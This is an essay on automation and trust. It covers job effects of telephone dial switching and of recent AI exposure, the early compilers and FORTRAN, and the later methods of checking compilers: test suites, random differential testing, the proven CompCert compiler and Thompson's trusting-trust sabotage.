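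They then used complete census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare women of the same age in the same city before and after its cutover, and compared those changes with changes in cities that hadn't yet switched. This removes the effects of permanent differences between cities and of trends that affected every city, such as girls staying longer at school. The results could still have been biased if AT&T had automated wherever other jobs were plentiful. But city size explained far more about which cities got the machines than local labour conditions did, and the results held when Feigenbaum and Gross controlled for the job growth each city could expect.

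The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a cutover. These jobs made up only about 2% of employment for women of that age at any one time, but up to 40% of operators left each year, so many more women held one at some point. The loss may have eliminated an entry-level job option for 10% to 15% of the most affected age groups.

Yet the employment rate of the young women who came later did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about as much as operator jobs, and more took lower-paid work such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages in these jobs fell significantly, although wage records for the period are limited.

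The jobs seem to have come back because employers found new uses for young women once telephone companies stopped hiring them, which is step 4 of the shirt example. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, and the dial system hadn't made the economy productive enough to explain the recovery. Cities that depended heavily on manufacturing replaced fewer of the jobs, as did places where the Depression had reduced demand.

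#### What happened to the women who already had the job

Following the existing operators was harder, because most women changed their surname on marriage, which made them hard to match between censuses. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach historical records to their ancestors. A descendant who knows that a grandmother married in 1922 can link the records under her maiden and married names. The researchers traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940.

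Where possible, the study matched each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood. Operators in cities with cutovers were less likely to have the same job ten years later, and less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, while older women in particular tended to leave the workforce. Many women stopped working when they married, which limits the average effect. But telephone work was one of the few jobs that offered women a career, and losing it hurt those who had wanted one.

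The two results are compatible because they concern different women. Suppose a town has 100 operators and the machine replaces 70 of them. Over the next ten years, local offices create 70 typing jobs, and school-leavers take all of them. The town then has as many jobs as before, and a girl leaving school is as likely to find one, but the 70 operators who were replaced are worse off. In their research brief for Cato, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, Feigenbaum and Gross call fears at the time about future workers "misplaced", but add that automation was "not entirely benign" for the women it replaced.

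The study is good evidence that a town can absorb the loss of one large occupation, but much weaker evidence that it can absorb the loss of many at once. Operators were a small share of all workers, and demand for female office staff was rising across the country. The telephone exchange could also do only one job, so it didn't threaten the typing jobs that displaced women could take.

### What the 2026 data show

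In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for the effects of AI in the records of ADP, a payroll company. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how far a language model could take over their tasks. They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

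Between 2022 and 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. Had those jobs kept pace with the others, there would have been 110. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this difference as a gap of 19%, because 89 is 19% less than 110. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young workers. Departures from exposed jobs didn't rise, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

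The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is growing, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused it. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this shrinks the decline from 18 to 9 percentage points on a related measure that compares the most and least exposed groups. The adjustment may remove a separate problem, such as the pandemic's effect on schooling, or it may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books. The ADP payroll sample also contains relatively few small firms, and a national survey shows a much smaller gap for 2022 to 2024, about 2 points compared with 13 in the ADP data.

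Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home, and beginners are harder to supervise and train at a distance. AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires on its own. When Lambert and Schindler analyzed them together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply, and often they couldn't distinguish it from zero. The timing supports their case, since junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT (Forked Lightning, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*).

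Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with their payroll data. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they allowed for remote work. They also found the gap among young bank tellers, receptionists and others whose jobs can't be done from home, which is hard to explain by remote work alone. Peter Cappelli, a management professor, told Fortune (2026) that *The Broken Ladder* has "only very indirect measures of remote work" and even weaker measures of AI use. Lambert and Schindler themselves don't rule out large effects from AI, and their data stop in 2025.

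The explanations may also overlap. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that software could read, which made the work easier to hand to AI later. If so, a calculation that attributes each lost hire to only one of the two causes will be misleading.

Evidence from firms that pay for AI seems to contradict the gloomier reading. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports on a study of more than 21,000 American firms, which found that entry-level staff grew by 12% in the two years after adoption at the firms investing most in AI. But firms that buy a lot of new software are often growing anyway, so the study doesn't show how many people they would have hired without AI.

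Unemployment among young graduates has risen over the last three years. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, and concludes that AI probably isn't causing the weak job market. This is a fair argument against blaming AI for the whole rise, but it doesn't account for the 19% gap, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence within occupations that employ few graduates.

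In the payroll data, experienced workers have kept their positions and entrants are missing out. The dial system had the reverse effect, hurting women who already had jobs and leaving later entrants about as likely to find work as before. Growth in less exposed occupations has made up for most of the loss in the payroll sample, so total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds is down by only 1.9%, which does not resemble the mass unemployment that the 1964 committee expected. The payroll totals don't show whether someone who would have started as a programmer in 2022 is now doing work of similar skill and pay, as the typists did, or has taken a lower-paid job, as the women who went to serve food did.

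## The first compilers and their doubters, 1952 to 1960

In the early 1950s, when programming was still a new trade, a few programmers began writing programs to do part of their work. They called this *automatic programming*, and many of their colleagues thought it would never be good enough to use. Most of the evidence in 1954 supported the doubters, although they turned out to be wrong about FORTRAN. People who defend AI coding tools today often cite them as an example of mistaken experts.

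### Programming by hand

Grace Hopper learned to program on the Mark I, a computer that a US Navy crew ran during the Second World War. In her *Keynote Address* (1978) to a conference on programming languages, she recalled that the manual listed the machine's codes and programmers had to work out the rest. She later wrote programs in octal, a base-eight notation that converts easily to binary. She got so used to it that she sometimes subtracted in octal in her chequebook, which then didn't balance.

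Every instruction had a numbered position in the machine's storage, and other instructions referred to it by that number. Suppose a program occupied positions 100 to 150, and the programmer had left out an instruction after 109. Inserting it would move everything from 110 onwards by one position, and the programmer would have to correct every reference to anything that had moved. Programmers usually avoided this with a patch. They replaced the instruction at 109 with a jump to an empty position, say 200. There they put the old instruction, then the missing one, then a jump back to 110. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote that after a few such repairs the path through a program looked like a can of spaghetti.

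John Backus, who joined IBM in 1950, enjoyed this kind of work. His *Programming in America in the 1950s* describes an error that appeared on every other pass through a loop of punched paper tape. Someone had glued the tape into a Möbius strip, so the machine read every number in reverse on those passes.

Hand-coding was expensive. *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) estimates that programmers usually cost a computer centre at least as much as the computer did, and that finding errors took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. So if a centre spent $100 on programmers and $100 on the machine, up to $150 of the $200 went on writing and correcting programs. That share would rise as computers got cheaper.

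### Hopper's A-0

Programmers already saved effort by reusing *subroutines*, pieces of program for common jobs such as calculating a sine, which they copied by hand from each other's notebooks. Each subroutine began at position 0, so anyone who copied it into the middle of a program had to add the new starting position to every address in it. Hopper found that programmers were bad at both adding and copying, and could miscopy a letter B as the number 13.

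A computer copies and adds very well. Between October 1951 and May 1952 Hopper wrote A-0, a program for the UNIVAC computer that did this part of the job:

1. For each operation, the programmer wrote a "call word" that identified a subroutine, and specified where to find its inputs and put its results.
2. A-0 found the subroutine in a library.
3. It copied the subroutine into the new program and filled in the correct addresses.
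4. It wrote the finished program onto a separate tape.

UNIVAC had only 1,000 words of storage, so A-0 went through the programmer's list of operations once, from start to finish. This made forward jumps difficult. If operation 17 had to jump to operation 28, A-0 had not yet determined where 28 would be. Hopper had played basketball under rules that barely let a player move with the ball, so players would pass to a teammate, run ahead and receive the ball again. She handled the jump in a similar way. A-0 sent it to a reserved area of memory and, on reaching operation 28, added a second jump from there to that operation.

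Hopper called A-0 a compiler because it took things out of a library and compiled them. She admitted that nobody would call it one today, since it translated no formulas and had little or no programming language. People in the field told her that a computer could not write a program because it lacked human imagination and dexterity. She replied that the dexterity was in the program a person had already written.

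Grace Hopper took 200 copies of her paper on A-0 to a conference in Pittsburgh in May 1952 and carried about 100 home. She cited this as proof of how little interest there was, though about 100 people had taken a copy. By the end of 1953, a successor, A-2, had users including the Army Map Service, New York University and the laboratory at Livermore, and some wrote letters saying it saved time.

### The formula system at MIT

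By January 1954 J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had a more ambitious system running on Whirlwind, a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Users could write equations in a notation close to ordinary algebra, with single letters for variables. The system turned each equation into a subroutine, kept the subroutines on a magnetic drum and called them in one after another. Backus considers it the first working algebraic compiler, though some historians give that title to AUTOCODE, which Alick Glennie wrote in Britain in 1952.

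Programmers largely ignored the MIT system. A 1954 conference article that Laning co-wrote gave it fewer than three of its 28 pages. For more than a year afterwards, a Navy newsletter reported at length on work on Whirlwind without mentioning the system. Backus blames the prejudice of professional programmers.

Prejudice may have played a part, but the system also had practical drawbacks. It made programs run about ten times slower, partly because Laning and Zierler had designed it when Whirlwind had very little storage, and it ran on only one computer. Backus remarks in the same essay that an elegant system for a one-of-a-kind machine could remain obscure while a clumsy one for a popular IBM machine did well.

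### The case for doubt in 1954

Backus says that all the early automatic programming systems slowed the machine by a factor of five or ten. At a conference in 1958 he had given a wider range for the same systems, saying that many ran at between a half and a tenth of the machine's real speed (Backus, *Automatic Programming*). A customer paying a great deal for a fast computer would therefore lose much of its speed.

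Promoters had also oversold the systems. Backus remembers publicity that credited some of them with "almost human abilities" to understand what a user wanted. In practice, they did clerical tasks, were hard to use and had many exceptions. Customers had learned to expect new systems to have undisclosed restrictions.

IBM's next large scientific computer, the 704, made the problem harder. Earlier machines had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers in the same calculation, so each such addition or multiplication required a subroutine. These subroutines were so slow that other inefficiencies added proportionally little to the running time. If a calculation spent 90 seconds on them and 10 seconds on bookkeeping, such as counting loops and finding data, a translator that doubled the bookkeeping time would lengthen the run from 100 seconds to 110.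 The 704 had floating-point circuits that did this arithmetic about ten times faster. The arithmetic would then take 9 seconds, and the same translator would lengthen the run from 19 seconds to 29, or by about half.

So the programmers who said nobody could automate efficient programming were generalising from every system they had used, and had a sound technical reason to expect the next one to look worse.

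#### The priesthood

Some of the resistance had more to do with status. Backus writes that many programmers came to see themselves as a "priesthood" guarding mysteries too complex for ordinary people. They welcomed simple aids that spared them drudgery but derided plans to let outsiders write programs. He quotes two colleagues who noted in 1954 that many professionals had strongly opposed even the use of decimal numbers.

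Hamming tells a similar story about the symbolic assembler, which translated assembly language into binary. He guessed that about 1% of the older programmers were interested when a good one appeared. The rest thought it was for "sissies" and a waste of machine time, though when pressed they admitted that they wasted more machine time finding errors under the old method. Earlier, he and his colleagues had recommended a symbolic system to about 100 people who ate in the same IBM cafeteria, and he recalled that only one was interested.

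These recollections need some caution because Backus, Hopper and Hamming were all on the winning side and gave their accounts decades later. Hamming's 1% is a guess, and Backus calls his own impressions biased. Backus also believed for years that the idea of using algebra in FORTRAN came from a demonstration of the MIT system, until an old letter showed that his group was already working on it when he asked for the demonstration. The doubters left much less testimony, and they might have talked more about run times and less about mysteries.

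Hopper later attributed such resistance to human nature, saying, "Humans are allergic to change" (quoted in the University of Illinois' *Taylor Made*, 2018). This can't be the whole explanation, because a programmer with no attachment to the old methods would still have rejected a system that ran ten times slower.

Managers raised a stranger objection. In 1955 Hopper's group built a small trial compiler for business programs written in English. To impress the managers who controlled the budget, the group replaced the English words with French ones, and then with German. The computer only compared patterns of bits, so the language made no difference. But the managers decided that an American computer couldn't possibly understand French or German, and Hopper's group spent four months assuring them that it would use only English.

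The doubters Backus and Hopper describe are programmers, customers and managers. Neither mentions public alarm, and hardly anyone outside the trade would have known what a compiler was. The doubters mostly thought a compiler would waste expensive machine time, and a customer who found that it did could go back to coding by hand. They weren't predicting a disaster, so the episode is a good example of experts underestimating a tool but not of a panic.

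### How FORTRAN made loops cheap

Backus proposed FORTRAN to his manager at IBM in late 1953, mainly because programming cost so much. His group assumed that customers might well reject the system if compiled programs ran only half as fast as hand-coded ones. They therefore regarded designing the language as the easy part and put most of their effort into making the compiled programs fast.

Scientific programs spend much of their time working through tables of numbers, which programmers call arrays. In FORTRAN, A(I,J) means the number in row I and column J of table A. But a computer's storage is a single line of cells, so the compiler had to convert each pair of row and column numbers into a position on that line.

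Take a table of 20 rows that occupies the line column by column. The entry in row I and column J is at position I + 20 × (J − 1). To add up row 3, the program needs positions 3, 23, 43 and so on. It could work out each position from the formula, but that takes a multiplication every time. A good hand-coder would see that the position simply rises by 20 and would add 20 to the last one, which was much faster. The FORTRAN compiler managed to do the same:

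1. *Finding the loop.* A FORTRAN programmer repeats a group of lines with a DO statement. For example, DO 5 J = 1, 20 makes the machine carry out the lines that follow, as far as the one numbered 5, with J equal to 1, then 2, and so on up to 20.
2. *Replacing the multiplication.* If a DO statement controlled J, then J rose in equal steps, and the compiler could use an addition. If the program changed J in some other way, the compiler used the full calculation. Looking only at DO statements missed some opportunities, but it kept the analysis manageable.
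3. *Moving work out of the loop.* Where it could, the compiler put a calculation before a loop instead of inside it, so that the machine did it once rather than hundreds of times.
4. *Sharing out the registers.* The 704 had three index registers, which were special cells for keeping track of positions in a table. The compiler first wrote the program as if the machine had as many as it needed. It then simulated the program's path, using random numbers to decide which way each branch would go, and estimated which parts would run most often. Finally it assigned the three real registers so that the busiest parts seldom had to wait for one.

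The compiler surprised even the team that wrote it. Backus recalls that it rearranged calculations in ways they wouldn't have thought of as programmers, though whoever wrote the relevant part could usually explain what it had done.

### What the FORTRAN team promised

The team also made some bad predictions. In a November 1954 report, they wrote that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". They included no special means of finding errors in formulas, and suggested that a user could check a program by working backwards to the original problem. As a result, the first version was weak at catching mistakes in how users wrote their statements. The team also claimed that compiled programs would run about as fast as hand-coded ones. Backus later said they had based this claim more on faith than on knowledge.

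In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus and two colleagues gave talks to customers who had ordered a 704. They said the compiler would be ready in about six months, and their estimate stayed at about six months until they released it in April 1957. Most of their listeners were sceptical, especially about how fast the compiled programs would run.

A listener who disbelieved everything in those talks would have been right about the schedule and debugging but wrong about speed, the most important claim. The team had no working compiler to show him, so his best evidence was the poor record of earlier systems.

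### A program from 1957

In February 1957, Backus, Beeber and colleagues described one job in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*. The programmer had taken a one-day course and spent some more time with the manual. He wrote the program in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The 704 took six minutes to translate them into about 1,000 machine instructions.

He ran the program and got the wrong answer. He studied the output and traced the error to a statement he had written himself. After he rewrote the statement and recompiled the program, the result was correct. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown amount of time to find the errors, and that the hand-coded version wouldn't have run noticeably faster.

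Three eight-hour days are six times as long as four hours. But the three days are one man's estimate for work he never did, and the team warned that a single case is seldom a good measure of a system, particularly when its developers picked the case. This one does look favourable, since it produced about 21 instructions per statement, whereas Backus put the average at seven the following year.

The error shows why the promise about debugging was unrealistic. The compiler translated what the programmer had written, which wasn't what he meant, and no grammar check would have caught the difference. FORTRAN did make the mistake easier to find, because he had 47 lines to search instead of 1,000.

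### The first customer run

In April 1957 David Sayre and Grace Mitchell, two members of the team, tried to punch copies of the compiler onto cards for every customer with a 704. Each copy took about 2,000 cards. They made so many errors that after a whole night they had only one or two decks, and the team distributed the system on magnetic tape instead.

One deck apparently went out anyway, with no label or instructions, to Westinghouse's Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh, which used its 704 for nuclear reactor calculations. Herbert Bright, who led the group that received it, told the story in 1971 in *FORTRAN Comes to Westinghouse-Bettis, 1957*. As Backus summarises it, Bright's group guessed what the cards were and worked out how to use them. On the first attempt, the compiler printed a message that a particular statement was missing a comma. The group then got the test program to compile,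 and it produced 28 pages of correct results, apart from some layout faults. Backus dates this to 20 April, while the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on April 19th* gives 19 April.

A later retelling, *God is real unless declared integer* (michalbrennek, 2026), describes a reel of tape arriving at Bettis with a program that people who worked with computers had believed impossible. Bright remembered cards instead of tape, and michalbrennek's own historical notes, *FORTRAN I*, call the delivery a binary deck. The word "impossible" is fair only if it refers to speed. Laning and Zierler had been translating formulas for more than three years by then, and The Shape of Code's *Grace Hopper* reports good evidence for at least 28 compilers in 1957. Even FORTRAN had already been useful outside IBM, since programmers at United Aircraft had worked with an unfinished version from the summer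 of 1956.

### How quickly customers came round

Interest grew once the complete system began producing programs. In April 1958, a year after the release, a survey of 26 computer centres with a 704 found that more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. Many used it for 80% or more of their work, and nearly all used it for some.

Later that year Backus reported that FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for these computers. That figure covered only 66 machines of one model, at about sixty sites, though people sometimes repeat it as if it described programming in general. Some 265 sites had requested IBM's FORTRAN for the much more common 650, but Backus didn't know how much they used it.

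The figure also counts machine instructions rather than the lines programmers wrote. At seven instructions per statement, 100 FORTRAN statements would produce as many instructions as 700 lines of hand-written code. A centre could therefore get half its instructions from FORTRAN when only an eighth of its programmers' lines were in FORTRAN.

The best evidence on cost came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records. Its cost for each working, debugged instruction was about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with symbolic code. Backus says the two kinds of program ran at about the same speed and were about the same length, which matters because needlessly long programs would have lowered the cost per instruction. Programming and debugging usually made up between half and three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem.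 Cutting that part by three-quarters would reduce a $100 bill to about $63 if programming had been half of it, or about $44 if three-quarters. IBM stood to benefit from these numbers, but the 704 centres could check the claim about speed for themselves by timing the same job both ways.

The doubters were wrong about speed, and it took about a year of ordinary use to show it. Their fear of losing their special position was better founded. The team wanted engineers and scientists to write their own programs, and by early 1957 people who had never programmed were completing FORTRAN courses of one to three days. *Fortran*, IBM's history of the language, celebrates this opening of the field to outsiders. Backus doesn't mention any programmer who lost work because of it.

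FORTRAN's early history only partly supports the early-failure argument. The error messages started out poor and improved, and customers' bug reports kept the team busy until late in the summer of 1957. But the speed of the compiled programs, which people had doubted, was excellent from the start. Backus says that no other compiler handled loops and arrays as well until the middle and late 1960s, and that IBM's own later FORTRAN IV at first produced worse code than FORTRAN II. Customers didn't have to tolerate years of slow programs while the compiler matured, and they probably wouldn't have.

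By 1981 Backus himself believed that FORTRAN had done some harm. He thought that languages like it kept programmers thinking about one small step at a time, and that long familiarity with them would make better ways of programming hard to adopt. He admitted that this opinion was unpopular. His objection also differed from any he reports hearing in 1954, when programmers were worried about speed.

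## How compilers came to be trusted, 1960 to the 2020s

FORTRAN's first customers could check its speed with a clock, but it was harder to check whether a compiler had translated a program correctly. At first there was no agreed definition of "correctly". Manufacturers sold their own versions of the same language, so a program could give different answers on different companies' computers. If a customer complained, the manufacturer could reply that its version was meant to work that way.

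### Standards and test suites

A language *standard* is a published document that defines which programs are valid and what each one must do when it runs. FORTRAN got an American standard in 1966, and COBOL, the main language for business programs, got one in 1968. A standard serves as a *specification*, a description of what a program must do that is precise enough to check the result against, so customers could now identify the clause that a compiler had violated.

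People still had to check the compilers. Hopper supervised the development of test programs for COBOL compilers while she was in the Navy, and the Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service later ran such programs on manufacturers' compilers. Its *Validation Summary Report*, from the 1970s, describes the procedure. Testers compiled and ran a series of "audit routines", COBOL programs that each contained many tests and reported which ones the compiler had passed. A test might add two known numbers and compare the stored total with the correct one. If the compiler couldn't process a test, the testers removed that test and ran the rest.

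A companion *Validation Summary Report* states that the purpose was to identify each language element that a compiler handled differently from the standard. NTIS, a US government agency that sold technical reports and software, offered the audit routines for $550 in North America and $880 elsewhere, so a manufacturer could find its compiler's failures before the government did.

The US Department of Defense went further with Ada, a language it had commissioned for the computers inside weapons and other equipment. It trademarked the name and for several years let vendors use it only for compilers that passed an official test suite. Some of the tests were faulty programs that the compiler had to reject. The certificates expired, so vendors had to keep passing newer versions of the suite. But a compiler could pass and still be impractical. The first to pass, New York University's Ada/Ed in 1983,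 was far too slow for ordinary work.

Compiler developers also built up collections of *regression tests*. When developers fix a bug, they keep the small program that exposed it as a permanent test. Anyone who later changes the compiler runs the whole collection and finds out at once if the old bug has come back.

These suites are limited to programs somebody thought of writing. In 1995, the makers of a commercial test suite reported that they had found defects in integer division in 12 of the 20 commercial compilers they evaluated. Division is a basic feature, and C had had a standard for six years by then. The manual for CompCert, a C compiler whose developers wanted to rule out such errors by proof, cites the report.

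### Miscompilation

A compiler that crashes is annoying, but the programmer at least notices. *Miscompilation* is worse. It is a compiler error in which a correct program is silently turned into wrong machine instructions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, give a five-line example, which looks like this with clearer names:

```
int is_greater(void) {
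    signed char small = 1;
    unsigned char large = 255;
    return small > large;
}
```

The function tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so it should return 0, which means "no" in C. The version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 produced code that returned 1, which means "yes". The code probably compared 1 with −1 instead, because the computer stores 255 as eight ones in a row, which mean −1 when treated as a signed number.

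These five lines are correct, so a programmer could not find a mistake by rereading them. The usual advice for avoiding compiler bugs is to turn off *optimizations*, the rewriting a compiler does to make programs faster, but that didn't help here. The standard version of GCC compiled the function correctly. The bug was only in Ubuntu's copy, which its developers had modified heavily.

### Testing compilers against each other

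To find bugs that nobody had thought to test for, Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. Random testing of compilers goes back to 1962, but the older tools could generate only simple programs or ones whose correct result was unclear. Csmith finds bugs by *differential testing*, which works as follows:

1. *Generate a program.* Csmith writes a random C program that has only one correct result. This is difficult because the C standard lists 191 kinds of "undefined behaviour", such as exceeding the largest number a signed integer can hold, for which it accepts any result at all. Csmith has to avoid all of them.
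2. *Add a summary.* The program ends by combining the values of its main variables into one number and printing it.
3. *Compile it several times.* The tester compiles the program with several different compilers and runs each version.
4. *Compare the results.* If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the odd one out is the likely culprit.
5. *Shrink the program.* Compiler developers ignore a bug report based on a huge random program, so the tester cuts it down to a few lines that still go wrong.

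The method works without anyone knowing the right answer in advance. It would miss an error that every compiler made in the same way, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers print the same wrong number.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes how researchers reported more than 325 new bugs to the developers of 11 compilers over three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others, including several compilers that companies routinely used for safety-critical equipment. Each of the five commercial compilers failed in both ways within a few hours. Most of the reports were for two open-source compilers, GCC (79) and LLVM (202). About a third of the reports for these two were miscompilations, and the rest were crashes. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to hold up a release.

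Yang and colleagues also ran a million random programs through old and new versions of both compilers. The table gives the rate of wrong-code errors for some of those versions.

| Compiler version | Year of release | Wrong-code error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.0.0 | 2001 | 0.0416% |
| GCC 3.3.0 | 2003 | 0.0062% |
| GCC 4.1.0 | 2006 | 0.0426% |
| GCC 4.5.0 | 2010 | 0.0054% |
| LLVM 1.9 | 2006 | 0.2058% |
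| LLVM 2.4 | 2008 | 7.542% |
| LLVM 2.8 | 2010 | 0.0002% |

These rates did not fall steadily as the compilers aged. GCC's rate was about the same in 2006 as in 2001, and LLVM's rose more than 35-fold in two years before falling very low. Developers keep adding optimizations and rebuilding compiler internals, and new code brings new bugs. LLVM's great improvement came while its developers were fixing the bugs that Csmith had found, often within hours of a report.

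That also makes the last LLVM figure look somewhat better than it should, since Yang and colleagues measured the improvement with the same kind of program they had used to find the bugs. LLVM 2.8 surely had other errors that Csmith couldn't find. For instance, Csmith didn't generate strings or floating-point numbers.

Time and popularity did contribute. Csmith's 202 bugs were only about 2% of all the bug reports LLVM had received, and nearly all the others came from ordinary use or development. Yang and colleagues also say that TCC, a compiler so simple that it ought to be easy to get right, was much buggier than GCC or LLVM, which had far more users. But having more users helps only if some of them report bugs and somebody fixes them.

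### What CompCert proves

A compiler that handles a million test programs correctly may still get the next one wrong. CompCert's developers tried to prove a result that covers every program. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, described the first version in 2009. The theorem, in plain terms, is that if CompCert compiles a C program without reporting an error, the resulting code does only what the C program allows.

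To state this precisely, the developers had to define mathematically what C programs and machine instructions do. They then divided the compiler's work into 15 passes and proved that each pass preserves the program's behaviour, which means the whole sequence does too. For an expression such as *a + b*, the proof assumes that the compiler has translated *a* and *b* correctly and shows that the compiled code then adds them correctly. A program called Rocq (formerly Coq) checks every step of the proof, which would fill hundreds of pages on paper.

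The proof leaves out a good deal:

- It covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms. The remainder includes some early simplification of the C text and the final steps that assemble the instructions and link them with other code.
- It doesn't cover how long a program takes or how much memory it uses.
- It can't tell whether the C program was what the programmer wanted. The man who got a wrong answer from FORTRAN in 1957 because of his own faulty statement would have got one from CompCert too.
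- It relies on other software. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq itself. They think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would prove something false through such a bug by accident.

Csmith was a good test of whether this effort was worthwhile. It did find miscompilations in CompCert, six of them in the unproved code that first processes the C text. Two more bugs involved a PowerPC instruction that has only 16 bits for a certain number. CompCert's mathematical description of the processor omitted this limit, so the compiler could produce a number that didn't fit. The proof was valid for the processor as described, which differed slightly from the real one. Luckily, the assembler rejected the oversized numbers.

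Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimizations, though it had found bugs in the optimizations of every other compiler. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, it could no longer find any cases where CompCert's development version produced wrong code. The developers had also responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to cover more of the early processing.

Most people have preferred compilers that produce faster code than CompCert does. Programs compiled with CompCert run about 10% slower than those compiled with GCC at its first level of optimization. At the third level, CompCert's developers report a gap of 20% on their website, measured against an older GCC.

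### Compilers in aircraft

Aviation regulators have never simply trusted compilers. They usually require the manufacturer to test the compiled program, which should reveal the compiler's mistakes along with any other errors. A manufacturer that wants to rely on a tool to skip or reduce a required check must put the tool through *tool qualification*, a formal process of showing that the tool is dependable enough for that purpose.

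In early 2026 CompCert was qualified in this way for a flight computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional airliners. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) calls it the first time a manufacturer could claim certification credit for critical avionics software from its use of a compiler. Proofs about the source code can now replace some of the testing of the compiled code. AbsInt sells CompCert and so has a commercial interest in the result, but its claim is limited to one compiler and one aircraft computer, and other tests remain.

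Getting that far had taken almost 70 years from the release of FORTRAN, and the credit depended on a mathematical proof as well as a long record of use. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes similar caution in the nuclear industry, where the developers of a control system for nuclear plants use CompCert but strictly avoid any extensions of it that have not been proved correct.

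### A compiler that is wrong on purpose

All of these methods are meant to find mistakes, but a compiler can also be sabotaged. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler could contain malicious code that appears nowhere in its source code.

The trick works because the C compiler is itself written in C, so developers use the old compiler to compile the new one. Thompson's harmless example is adding the symbol \v for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. The old compiler doesn't recognise \v, so a developer first writes the number 11 into the source and compiles it. The resulting compiler translates \v as 11, so he can then replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler still translates \v as 11.

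A saboteur can hide something worse in the same way:

1. He adds code that recognises the Unix login program and miscompiles it, so that it accepts a secret password as well as the real one.
2. He adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions whenever anyone compiles it.
3. He compiles this version and installs it as the official compiler.
4. He deletes both additions from the source.

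Anyone who reads the source will now find nothing wrong with it, but compiling it with the installed compiler produces another sabotaged compiler. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" can protect people from untrusted code.

David A. Wheeler described a countermeasure in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been sabotaged, the final program should match it bit for bit. The second compiler doesn't have to be perfect, but it mustn't contain the same trap. CompCert's proof doesn't remove the problem, since the software that turns CompCert's own source into a running program could also be sabotaged.

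### Bugs in the 2020s

Compilers still have bugs. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, found 66 in the latest versions of GCC and LLVM, including 30 miscompilations. They had a language model write more than half a million small functions based on real open-source code, and discarded the invalid ones. An ordinary program then combined the functions into test programs of up to tens of thousands of lines. Developers had fixed 56 of the bugs by publication.

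Between July 2024 and September 2026, LLVM's developers fixed at least 124 miscompilations that could plausibly affect Rust programs (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, *Proving the Wrong Program*, 2026). That is more than four a month in a compiler that people generally regard as very reliable.

People can regard it that way because the bugs rarely affect the programs they actually write. Tan and colleagues compiled 13 existing Rust programs with versions of the compiler that had known bugs, then with the same versions after the fix. In 447 of 552 comparisons, the two compiled programs were identical to the last byte. In the other 105, either the instructions were the same or the two programs gave the same results on every input tested. They used only bugs they had already triggered on the same kind of processor, so the programs could in principle have been affected. These were specialised programs,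 and the exact proportion won't hold everywhere, but Tan and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary Linux software that also found little effect.

Compiler bugs do affect some programmers. *Understanding Typing-Related Bugs in Solidity Compiler* (2025) summarises a study by Zhong, who collected 644 code changes from real projects to see how GCC and LLVM bugs affected those projects and how programmers worked around the bugs. For everyday software, though, CompCert's manual describes miscompilation as a minor annoyance, because programmers put far more bugs into the source than the compiler adds. That seems right, and it's a strong endorsement of ordinary compilers because it comes from people who have spent years arguing that they aren't safe enough.

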